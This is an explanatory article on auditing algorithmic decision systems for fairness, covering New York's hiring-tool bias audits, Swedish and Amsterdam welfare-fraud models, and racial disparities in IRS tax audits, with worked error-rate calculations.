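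A second argument applies even if the labels are accurate. Weerts and colleagues build on a framework that distinguishes people's innate potential, the abilities they have developed, and employers' measurements of those abilities. Two people with the same potential may differ in job knowledge because one went to a worse school. Someone who thinks applicants should not be disadvantaged by that difference can favour equal selection rates even when the base rates differ. This is a moral position that data cannot establish. Weerts and colleagues write that demographic parity treats the groups as equally deserving on average, "regardless of their ground-truth class".

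Selection rates are also more practical to compare, because an employer already has the two counts needed and a regulator can check the division in seconds. Disputes about true positive rates soon become disputes about how to define good work and how to estimate the performance of people who were never hired. Selection rates can be disputed too, since someone has to decide what counts as selection, but the parties can at least see what they disagree about. For example, some pymetrics clients saw two grades of recommendation and others saw five tiers, and an impact ratio may depend on which tier the auditor picks.

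### The case against, and some replies

An employer can equalise selection rates by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another. Hardt, Price and Srebro raised this objection when they proposed equal opportunity, and noted that this can happen without ill intent, because a model may have too little training data on one group. The tool in the example identifies capable applicants well in group A but hardly better than chance in group B, where 12 of the 27 people it selects are capable and a random draw would include about 11.

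Supporters can reply that the employer can detect this failure among the applicants the tool advances. If 80 per cent of those from A do well at interview and 44 per cent of those from B do, the employer can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about the people it rejected. This seems a good reply, but it supports adding precision to the audit, which Local Law 144 doesn't require. It also relies on the labels that supporters distrust, because interviewers can be as biased as managers.

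The other main objection is that even a perfectly accurate tool violates demographic parity when base rates differ. An employer with such a tool could achieve parity only by turning away capable people from the group with the higher base rate, or by advancing people from the other group who can't do the job.

Hardly any employer knows what share of each group's applicants is qualified. National figures on qualifications don't supply these base rates, because the people who apply for a given job are not a random sample of their group. An employer that attributes a low ratio to weaker applicants in one group is often relying on the same judgments that are being audited. But nobody has shown that the base rates are equal either, so both critics and defenders of the ratio may be guessing about them.

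The objection also matters more when a mistaken selection does more harm. Weerts and colleagues assume in their résumé example that every candidate would benefit from an interview, but in their lending example, a loan harms a borrower who later defaults. Advancing somewhat more people from a group with a lower base rate is therefore easier to defend at the interview stage than in lending or in a final hiring decision, where a mistake puts someone in a job they can't do.

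An employer can also reach parity by levelling down. The one in the example could reach a ratio of exactly 1.00 by advancing 54 people from A instead of 60. Six applicants would lose their interviews and nobody in B would gain one. Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness metrics are particularly prone to losing their value once they become targets.

Traditional US law addresses several of these objections by treating the selection rate as a starting point. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a plaintiff first shows that a practice causes a large statistical disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as serving a legitimate business purpose, and real differences in ability can be considered at this stage. The plaintiff can respond that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving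 Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 includes only the first of the three stages, so its impact ratio is useful for deciding which tools to examine more closely but is a poor basis for declaring a tool fair.

### What a good ratio leaves open

If every ratio in an audit is at least 0.8, then across the whole dataset the tool selected each group compared at a rate at least 80% as high as that of the most selected group. The data may come from many jobs and employers, so the ratios for particular jobs can still be below 0.8.

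Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used pymetrics. Overall, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic, 53.3 per cent of Asian and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.62 per cent of the positions they could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants, after correction for multiple tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications.

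Overall selection rates can hide differences within each job. The researchers give the example of a hypothetical tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet could have equal overall rates for men and women. The federal guidelines call for a comparison within each job, whereas the city's worked example appears to combine records from several employers into one table. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate a separate ratio for every position.

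Missing data are another weakness. About 60 per cent of the applicants in the pymetrics records had not reported their race. A Local Law 144 audit must state how many applicants it excludes for this reason, but it does not have to estimate how the tool treated them. Bommasani and colleagues think the missing data led them to underestimate adverse impact, partly because they could not test positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race.

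The ACLU of Florida objects to news coverage saying that employers must "prove their AI hiring software isn't sexist or racist". It says the audits don't fully evaluate discrimination, partly because the law covers only some kinds of tools.

### Few audits and little enforcement

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs didn't carry enough weight to meet the law's definition. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

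By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public audit reports. These reports can't show what impact ratios are typical in New York, because an employer with a bad ratio has a reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the 311 line about hiring tools never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per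 day.

All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had posted an audit, so the review could not show how many employers had failed to post a required one. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but it declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about or to study why complaints are so rare. One likely reason they are rare is that applicants who never receive a notice don't know that a tool rejected them.

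Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) describes his strategy as relying heavily on existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department had gained money, staff and a research division, and advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

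### Washington turns against selection-rate tests

While the city prepares to enforce its law more firmly, the federal government is abandoning the doctrine behind it, disparate impact, which holds that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. President Trump ordered a retreat from the doctrine in 2025. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional on 9 June 2026. The office argued that liability based on effects alone pushes employers to consider race when they hire. In its view, an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be related to the job. Under that standard, an impact ratio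 below 0.8 would do little by itself to show that a practice is unlawful.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

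Title VII remains in place, and federal agencies can't repeal state or city laws. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including New York, maintain that disparate-impact protections are still enforceable. Local Law 144 depends less on the federal guidelines than its wording might suggest. The city issued its rule under its own charter and code, and the rule contains its own formula for the impact ratio. Withdrawing the guidelines would remove the best-known benchmark for judging a ratio, but employers would still have to calculate and publish it.

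The rule takes its racial and ethnic categories from the federal EEO-1 report. On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending that report (Morrissette, 2026, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*). Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes the vote as a step towards rescinding the reporting requirements. If the report is ended, the city may have to write its own list of categories into the rule.

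## Welfare checks in Sweden and Amsterdam

Two European welfare authorities have used machine learning to choose which claims to investigate, and both collected evidence of a kind New York's employers don't have. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) investigated a random sample of claimants as well as those its model flagged. Amsterdam had investigators recheck the applications its model flagged before the model could affect anyone's benefits. Selection is a burden here, since D = 1 means the model flags someone for investigation. Y = 1 means the claim contains a mistake or deserves a closer look, so a false positive is a person who is investigated needlessly.

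### The Swedish data

Sweden's welfare agency pays a temporary allowance to parents who miss work to look after a sick child. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency introduced a system in 2013 that gives claimants a risk score and triggers an investigation if the score is high enough.

The most detailed public evidence is in Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, which explains how the newsroom and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet conducted their investigation. The agency refused to release its data, but ISF, the inspectorate that supervises it, had used the same data for a 2018 report and provided the data.

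The data cover 6,129 people whose claims the agency investigated in 2017. The agency used the model to select 5,082 of them and drew the other 1,047 at random. Each record shows whether investigators found a mistake. The journalists received five versions of the data, each with one characteristic (sex, birth abroad, foreign background, income or education). They could not link the versions, so they couldn't examine combinations such as women with a foreign background.

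The random cases serve the same purpose as the council's follow-up visits. The agency drew them from all claimants, not just unflagged ones, but this makes little difference because the model flagged only about one claimant in 190.

### From random cases to error rates

Lighthouse Reports filled in the confusion matrix for each group in four steps.

1. Estimate the size of each group. Men made up 43.94 per cent of the random sample. Applied to the 977,730 people who claimed in 2017, this gives about 429,600 men and 548,100 women.
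2. Estimate the base rates. The share of women in the random sample whose claims contained a mistake, multiplied by the number of women, gives the number of women with mistakes. The remaining women made none. The same goes for men.
3. Count the flagged cases. Investigators checked everyone in the model's sample, so the true and false positives come straight from the records.
4. Subtract. Mistakes that the model did not flag are false negatives, and the remaining unflagged people are true negatives.

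The table below shows these steps for women and men. The group sizes come from Lighthouse's calculation. The other inputs, including a base rate of 20 per cent for both sexes, are invented to bring the results close to the published ratios.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 548,100 | 429,600 |
| With a mistake | 109,620 | 85,920 |
| Without a mistake | 438,480 | 343,680 |
| True positives | 2,010 | 1,126 |
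| False positives | 1,340 | 606 |
| False negatives | 107,610 | 84,794 |
| True negatives | 437,140 | 343,074 |
| Selection rate | 0.61% | 0.40% |
| Precision | 60% | 65% |
| True positive rate | 1.83% | 1.31% |
| False positive rate | 0.31% | 0.18% |

The base-rate identity would give the same two error rates. Both are very low because the agency can investigate so few people. In these figures, a woman who made no mistake has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of a needless investigation, and a man about 2 in 1,000. A fair report needs both the ratio and the difference in percentage points, because the ratio alone sounds alarming and the difference alone sounds trivial.

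The ratios are also more reliable than the rates. Lighthouse describes the 977,730 sometimes as applications and sometimes as recipients. They are probably people, since Försäkringskassan's *Bidragsbrott* (2025) reports that about 900,000 parents are paid each year, while the agency made 4.6 million decisions on the allowance in 2021. Using 4.6 million as the total instead would divide every rate by almost five but leave the ratio between women and men unchanged, because the total appears in both groups' denominators and cancels out.

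### What the journalists found

The published results compare four pairs of groups. Each figure is the first group's rate divided by the second's.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

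The first group in each pair was selected for checks more often and had a higher false positive rate. The model also missed a larger share of the mistakes made by men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and higher earners. It therefore violates equalised odds, which requires both false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups.

The results for precision are more mixed. The model's flags were correct more often for people with a foreign background than for people with a Swedish background. They were also correct more often for people without degrees and people on lower incomes than for those with degrees or higher incomes. A defender of the model could therefore argue that it is, if anything, too lenient towards those groups. That argument does not apply to women, because the model flagged them more often than men and its flags on them were wrong more often. The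 random sample gave no sign that women made more mistakes than men.

### How much a sample of 1,047 can settle

Lighthouse Reports tested these gaps by bootstrapping. It drew 10,000 samples from its data, with replacement, and counted how often each gap reversed direction. The counts support the direction of the gaps but give no range for their size.

The invented figures allow a rough calculation of that range. With base rates of 20 per cent, the random sample would contain 470 women and 368 men without mistakes, and 117 women and 92 men with mistakes. If a and b are two such counts, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about √(1/a + 1/b). If we treat the flagged cases as a complete count, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of false positive rates is 1.5 to 2.0. The ratio of true positive rates, which is 1.4 in the table, has an interval of 1.1 to 1.8.

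The false positive result is more reliable because its denominator is the number of people without mistakes, who make up most of the sample, so even a large error in the base rates would not change it much. If women's true base rate were 25 per cent instead of 20, their false positive rate would rise by only about 7 per cent, while their true positive rate would fall by a fifth.

The finding that women make no more mistakes than men is uncertain, because a sample of this size could show equal shares even if the true shares differed by about 5 percentage points in either direction. But the true positive rates would be equal only if women made mistakes about 1.4 times as often as men, for instance 24 per cent against 17, which is a difference of more than 5 points.

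Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) gives formulas for how many cases an auditor needs for a good chance of detecting a gap in false positive or false negative rates, and advises treating the results as rough approximations. An agency planning a new random sample could use the formulas to decide how many people from each group to include.

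### Two tests of equal treatment

In its 2018 report, ISF compared each group's share of the mistakes found in the random sample with its share of those found by the model. In the invented figures, women account for 56 per cent of all mistakes and 64 per cent of those found by the model. The two shares match for every group only if the true positive rates are equal. ISF was therefore testing equal opportunity, although it described the test differently. It concluded that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment.

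The agency replied that it was unclear whether such tests were accepted ways of measuring equal treatment. This was a weak reply even at the time, because Hardt, Price and Srebro had published the equal opportunity metric two years earlier.

The agency later designed a procedure, which the journalists obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The agency first compares each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model flagged. A group fails if its share of flagged people is at least double or at most half its share of the sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. For a group that fails, the agency compares the group's share of flagged people with its share of the model's true positives, and a difference of more than 10 percentage points counts as a second failure. The legal department then decides whether the agency can use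 the model anyway.

When the journalists applied both steps to the 2017 data, every group passed the first step except people with higher education, whose share had halved. All groups passed the second step, so the agency could have kept using the model without changes.

The first step is easy to pass. Men were 44 per cent of the random sample, and the model would fail only if they fell to 22 per cent of the people it flagged. At that point it would be flagging about 3.5 women for every man, and a woman would be 2.8 times as likely as a man to be flagged.

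The second step is even weaker for small groups. A group's share of true positives equals its share of flagged people multiplied by its precision and divided by the model's overall precision. If a group makes up 8 per cent of flagged people, its share of true positives can be at most 8 points lower, so the group would pass even if every flag in the group were wrong.

The first step is a loose form of demographic parity, and the second is a loose form of predictive parity. Neither step uses the mistakes that investigators found in the random sample, although the agency had already collected the labels needed to compare error rates when it adopted the procedure.

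The same agency did not even have labels for another scheme, which compensates employers for high sick-pay costs. *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023) found that the agency considered its method of selecting cases for review accurate but had not checked whether it was, and that the method was hard to evaluate without random samples. Most of the cases that staff reviewed were rejected, often because the employer had not answered a request for more information, so a high rejection rate could easily be mistaken for high precision.

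### Why a mistake is not fraud

The Swedish data record mistakes whether or not the parent intended them, but the agency sends the claimants with the highest scores to control investigations, which it reserves for suspected intent. A model that is good at finding parents who misreport a day can still be poor at finding fraud, and its error rates by group may differ depending on whether the label is any mistake or only fraud.

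Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023) shows how much the labels can differ. The agency took a random sample of 8,320 applications from 2021 and asked employers and childcare providers whether the parent had been off work and the child at home. It found mistakes in 1,678, or 20.2 per cent. It counted a mistake as intentional if the parent had wrongly claimed at least two days, which 414 parents had done, but nobody investigated intent in these cases. Only 103 applications contained four or more wrong days.

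| Label | Applications | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Any mistake | 1,678 | 20.2% |
| At least two wrong days | 414 | 5.0% |
| At least four wrong days | 103 | 1.2% |

Under the two-day rule, a parent who claims a single day can never count as committing fraud, but a parent who claims two weeks has many chances to get two days wrong by accident. If one group tends to make longer claims, the rule will make that group look more dishonest.

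Court outcomes give a much lower figure. Lighthouse Reports found that in 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud involving this allowance and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. But convictions are also a proxy, and probably miss many deliberate false claims that are hard to prove. The true amount of fraud is probably between the courts' figure and the agency's.

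A stricter label would also make the random sample less useful. At the 2021 rates, 1,047 random cases would include about 210 with any mistake, 52 with at least two wrong days and 13 with at least four. Thirteen cases, divided between women and men, would be too few to estimate either group's true positive rate meaningfully.

Even the label "mistake" depends on what investigators can check. Parents declare on their honour that a child is ill, and Försäkringskassan acknowledges in *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019) that controls on this are missing or incomplete. Self-employed parents have no employer to confirm their absence. The calculation by group also assumes that investigators check random and flagged cases equally thoroughly. If they check flagged cases more thoroughly, they will find more mistakes among flagged people, and the model's precision will look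 too high.

### The agency's defence and the end of the model

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that a wrongful flag is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also said that its models were more accurate than random selection. That is compatible with the journalists' findings, since such a model can still make more errors about women than about men.

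The agency's first point, reported by Computer Weekly, is harder to accept: that people entitled to the allowance would receive it whether or not the system flagged them. Amnesty International reports that people whom the system wrongly flagged have complained of delays and legal hurdles in getting their money. Even a parent who eventually gets the full amount has had to wait and answer questions. If investigations did no harm, the agency would have had little reason to design an equal-treatment procedure for choosing whom to investigate. When the journalists asked why it had done so, it answered only that this was "appropriate".

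Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into the agency's model in June 2025. It closed the case in November because the agency had stopped using the model that summer and had no plans to bring it back (IMY, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI rules, and that it now received absence data from employers. If those data cover most claimants, they could also reveal many of the mistakes in claims that nobody investigates.

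Riksrevisionen (2026), the national audit office, found that the Swedish state does not work effectively against ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals, mainly because agencies, including this one, do too little to identify the risks beforehand. The government (Regeringen) accepted the criticism and noted that agencies are partly held back by uncertainty about which methods they may use. ISF had already shown that it works to investigate a random sample and record which groups its members belong to.

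### Amsterdam's training data

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, scored new applications for welfare benefits. The city wanted it to take over the first screening from caseworkers, who pass suspicious applications to investigators. The city also hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex or nationality. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

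The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled Y = 1 if they were "investigation-worthy", a judgment the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

A model trained on such data will overstate risk when it scores ordinary applicants. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but only 7 per cent of real applicants are. If investigation-worthy cases look the same in both populations, and so do the other cases, multiplying the model's odds by 0.07 ÷ 0.93 corrects them. A score at the threshold of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data, but only about 0.10 to 1 among real applicants. The threshold would therefore send people to investigators when the chance of finding anything was about 9 per cent.

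### The measure the city chose

Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures. These included the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision, and the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The city chose the false positive share as its standard of fairness.

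| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Whose true labels it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% | Nobody's |
| False discovery rate | FP ÷ (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% | The flagged |
| False positive share | FP ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% | The flagged |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% | The flagged and the unflagged |

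The city preferred the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate put too much weight on the model's efficiency. Dutch applicants fare worse on the false discovery rate, while non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the other three measures.

The false positive share also has a practical advantage. It equals the selection rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so a city that investigates everyone it flags can calculate it exactly. The false positive rate lacks this advantage, because it also depends on the base rate:

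false positive rate = false positive share ÷ (1 − base rate).

If the city had labels only for flagged people, the false positive rate could be from 27 to 100 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and from 17 to 100 per cent for Dutch applicants. The rate would be lowest if no unflagged people were investigation-worthy and 100 per cent if all of them were.

Solving the formula for the base rate gives 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. These rates are close to those in the training data and far above 7 per cent, so the four measures were almost certainly calculated on people whom the city had already investigated. High base rates make the choice of measure look more important than it would be in live use. Here, a gap of 4 points in false positive share becomes a gap of 18 points in false positive rate. If only 7 per cent of each group were investigation-worthy,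 the false positive rate would be 1.08 times the false positive share, and the city's measure would be a good substitute for the false positive rate, which it could not calculate.

False positive share is a poor substitute for false positive rate when base rates are high and unequal. If the city had brought both groups' false positive shares to 14 per cent in these data, the false positive rates would still have been 26 per cent for Dutch applicants and 35 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. False positive share also does not measure false negatives.

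The unequal base rates may also help explain the model's bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. If they sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker evidence, more of those investigations would have found nothing. A model trained on the results could learn that traits common among Dutch applicants signal low risk, and so become biased against non-Dutch applicants, even if the two groups were equally honest. Real differences between the groups, or biased judgments by investigators, could also produce the same base rates.

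### How the city labelled unflagged applications

The city evaluated the model in three settings, and obtained labels differently in each.

| Stage | Flagged applications | Unflagged applications |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Results of past investigations | Results of past investigations |
| Pre-pilot | Experts reinvestigated them | Caseworkers' judgment that no investigation was needed |
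| Pilot | Enforcement staff checked them | Income support staff processed them and could refer them for investigation |

Every case in the training and test data has a label, regardless of how the model would have classified it. But caseworkers had already selected these cases, so the error rates apply only to people who had aroused suspicion.

In the pre-pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For the rest, the city relied on the caseworkers' judgments. Anyone that both the model and the caseworkers missed counts as a true negative, so the model's true positive rate tends to look too high. The council made a more serious version of this error when it counted uncontacted households as "no need".

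The pilot followed in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse dates it from June to August, but the city's register dates it from April to July. The register entry, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, says enforcement staff first checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation. Unflagged applications went to income support staff, who could still refer them to enforcement. These referrals would catch some false negatives, but staff who know a model has cleared an application may look at it less carefully.

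Accounts of the human role in the pilot differ. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both could be partly right, because according to the register, a person handled every application, but only after the model had sorted it.

### Reweighting, and a bias that changed direction

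In the pre-pilot results, applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. The false positive share for people with a non-Western nationality was almost twice that for people with a Western nationality. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so the new model was less likely to treat traits associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of risk. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share.

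The difference between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, persisted. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made this worse. The gap in false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew.

Testing a reweighted model on old applications raises a further difficulty. The new model flags some people whom the first model did not, and the experts had reinvestigated only those the first model flagged. Lighthouse does not mention a second round of reinvestigation. Without one, the labels for newly flagged people would come from caseworkers, who had let most of them through. The false positive share would then lose its main advantage, because the city would be testing a rule that selects people nobody had selected before.

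In the pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023.

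Missing labels for unflagged applications cannot explain the reversal, because the false positive share doesn't use those labels and staff checked every application that the model flagged in the pilot.

The threshold is a better explanation for the number of investigations than for the change in which group had the higher false positive share. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, as one would expect of a model trained on so many investigation-worthy cases. Lowering the threshold normally raises the false positive share in every group. It could change which group has the higher share only if the groups' scores were distributed quite differently.

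The reweighting could have contributed to the reversal by nationality. It had brought the gap close to zero in the older data, so a modest change in who applied, or in how their traits related to mistakes, could have reversed it. This explanation fits the reversal by sex less well, because the city had not adjusted for sex and men were still at a disadvantage in the last test before the pilot. A change in the applicants could account for both reversals.

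A change in how cases were labeled could also explain the pilot's bias against women and Dutch applicants. Experts judged the flagged cases in the pre-pilot, while enforcement staff judged them in the pilot, when real benefits were at stake. If enforcement staff confirmed suspicions about men and non-Dutch applicants more readily, more of the flags against women and Dutch applicants would count as wrong. Caseworkers in the old process also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. But no published evidence shows that the enforcement staff applied a different standard to each group.

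Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. That difference is 1.4 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

The city could test the two main explanations by having investigators judge a mixed set of flagged applications from both periods without seeing the applicant's name, sex or nationality. The likely cause would be the labels if the reversal disappeared, and the applicants or the model if it persisted. No published account describes such a test.

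Ending the pilot also returned Amsterdam to its old screening process, in which caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch applicants. The city has promised a report on these biases but has repeatedly postponed it, according to Pulitzer Center. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which would have given it labels for everybody but treated every applicant as a suspect. A random sample like Sweden's would treat far fewer people as suspects and would let the city compare caseworkers and any future model against the same labels.

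## Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns, much as Sweden's welfare agency checked a random sample of claims. Anyone who wants to compare the IRS's treatment of Black and non-Black taxpayers doesn't know what unaudited taxpayers owed or, because the IRS doesn't record race, which taxpayers are Black. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found ways to make the comparison without this information.

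Their main data cover about 148 million individual returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000. The IRS chose which returns to audit using confidential methods that range from simple rules to risk scores. The researchers also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from the IRS's National Research Program for tax years 2010 to 2014. Auditors in this program examine each return almost line by line. Some kinds of return are more likely to be selected than others, so analysts weight each audited return by the number of returns it represents.

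Here D = 1 means that the IRS audits a return. The true label K is the dollar amount of tax the person underreported, rather than a yes or no.

Much of the study concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 to a taxpayer with three or more children. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax someone owes, the government pays them the difference. To claim for a child, the taxpayer must have lived with the child for more than half the year. The IRS conducts nearly all its audits of EITC claimants by letter, and in about two thirds of cases it withholds the refund until the audit ends. A claimant who doesn't reply generally loses the credit.

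### Estimating the gap without knowing anyone's race

Elzayn and colleagues first estimated b, the probability that a return's main filer is Black. They multiplied Black people's share of the population by the share of Black people with the filer's first name, the share with the filer's surname and the share living in the filer's neighbourhood. They then calculated the same product for non-Black people, and divided the first product by the sum of the two to get b. This method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably untrue, if only because relatives often live near each other.

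The researchers then used b in two estimators. The probabilistic estimator counts a filer with b = 0.8 as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one, and compares the two audit rates:

probabilistic gap = (sum of b × D) ÷ (sum of b) − (sum of (1 − b) × D) ÷ (sum of (1 − b))

The linear estimator fits a straight line to audits against b. Its slope is the predicted difference in audit rates between people with b = 1 and people with b = 0:

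linear gap = covariance of D and b ÷ variance of b

An invented example shows how each one goes wrong. Two neighbourhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each, and the analyst knows only b and the number of audits in each.

| | Neighbourhood 1 (b = 0.8) | Neighbourhood 2 (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 800 | 200 |
| Non-Black taxpayers | 200 | 800 |
| Audit rate, Black | 4% | 3% |
| Audit rate, non-Black | 2% | 1% |
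| Audits | 36 | 14 |

The IRS audits 38 of the 1,000 Black taxpayers and 12 of the 1,000 non-Black ones, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. The probabilistic estimator gives rates of 3.2 and 1.8 per cent, a gap of 1.3 points. This estimate is too low because it treats Black and non-Black people in the same neighbourhood as equally likely to be audited. The linear estimator compares the neighbourhoods' overall audit rates of 3.6 and 1.4 per cent. These differ by 2.2 points while b differs by 0.6, so the estimator extrapolates to a gap of 3.7 points between b = 0 and b = 1. It overestimates the gap by attributing the whole difference between neighbourhoods to race, although the IRS audits both groups more often in neighbourhood 1.

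The true gap lies between the two estimates if both of these patterns hold on average:

- Among people with the same b, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often.
- Among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher b more often.

If both patterns are reversed, the estimators swap roles as upper and lower bounds. If only one is reversed, both estimates err in the same direction and the true gap lies outside the range between them. The probabilities also have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the people with b = 0.8 are Black.

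There are reasons to expect both patterns. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and unmarried claimants may face more audits because of the rules about where children live. Some research also finds that Black people with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and in parts of the income range, lower incomes go with higher audit rates. The researchers checked the patterns by matching about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina's voter register, which includes voters' self-reported race. Both patterns held for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants, and data from six other states gave similar results. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the evidence for the second pattern was too weak to rely on.

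The distance between the bounds depends on how well names and addresses predict race. The probabilistic gap always equals the linear gap multiplied by a factor, the variance of b divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average of b. This factor is 0.36 in the example and about 0.60 in the tax data, so the bounds for the tax data are relatively closer together. An earlier method that doesn't assume these patterns gives bounds too wide to show which group the IRS audits more.

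### The size of the gap

| Taxpayers in 2014 | Overall audit rate | Estimated gap between Black and non-Black taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54% | 0.81 to 1.34 points |
| EITC claimants | 1.45% | 1.96 to 2.90 points |
| Everyone else | 0.31% | 0.10 to 0.18 points |

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4. The upper estimate for people who didn't claim the credit is not a reliable upper bound, and in the North Carolina data the true gap for this group was slightly larger than the linear estimate.

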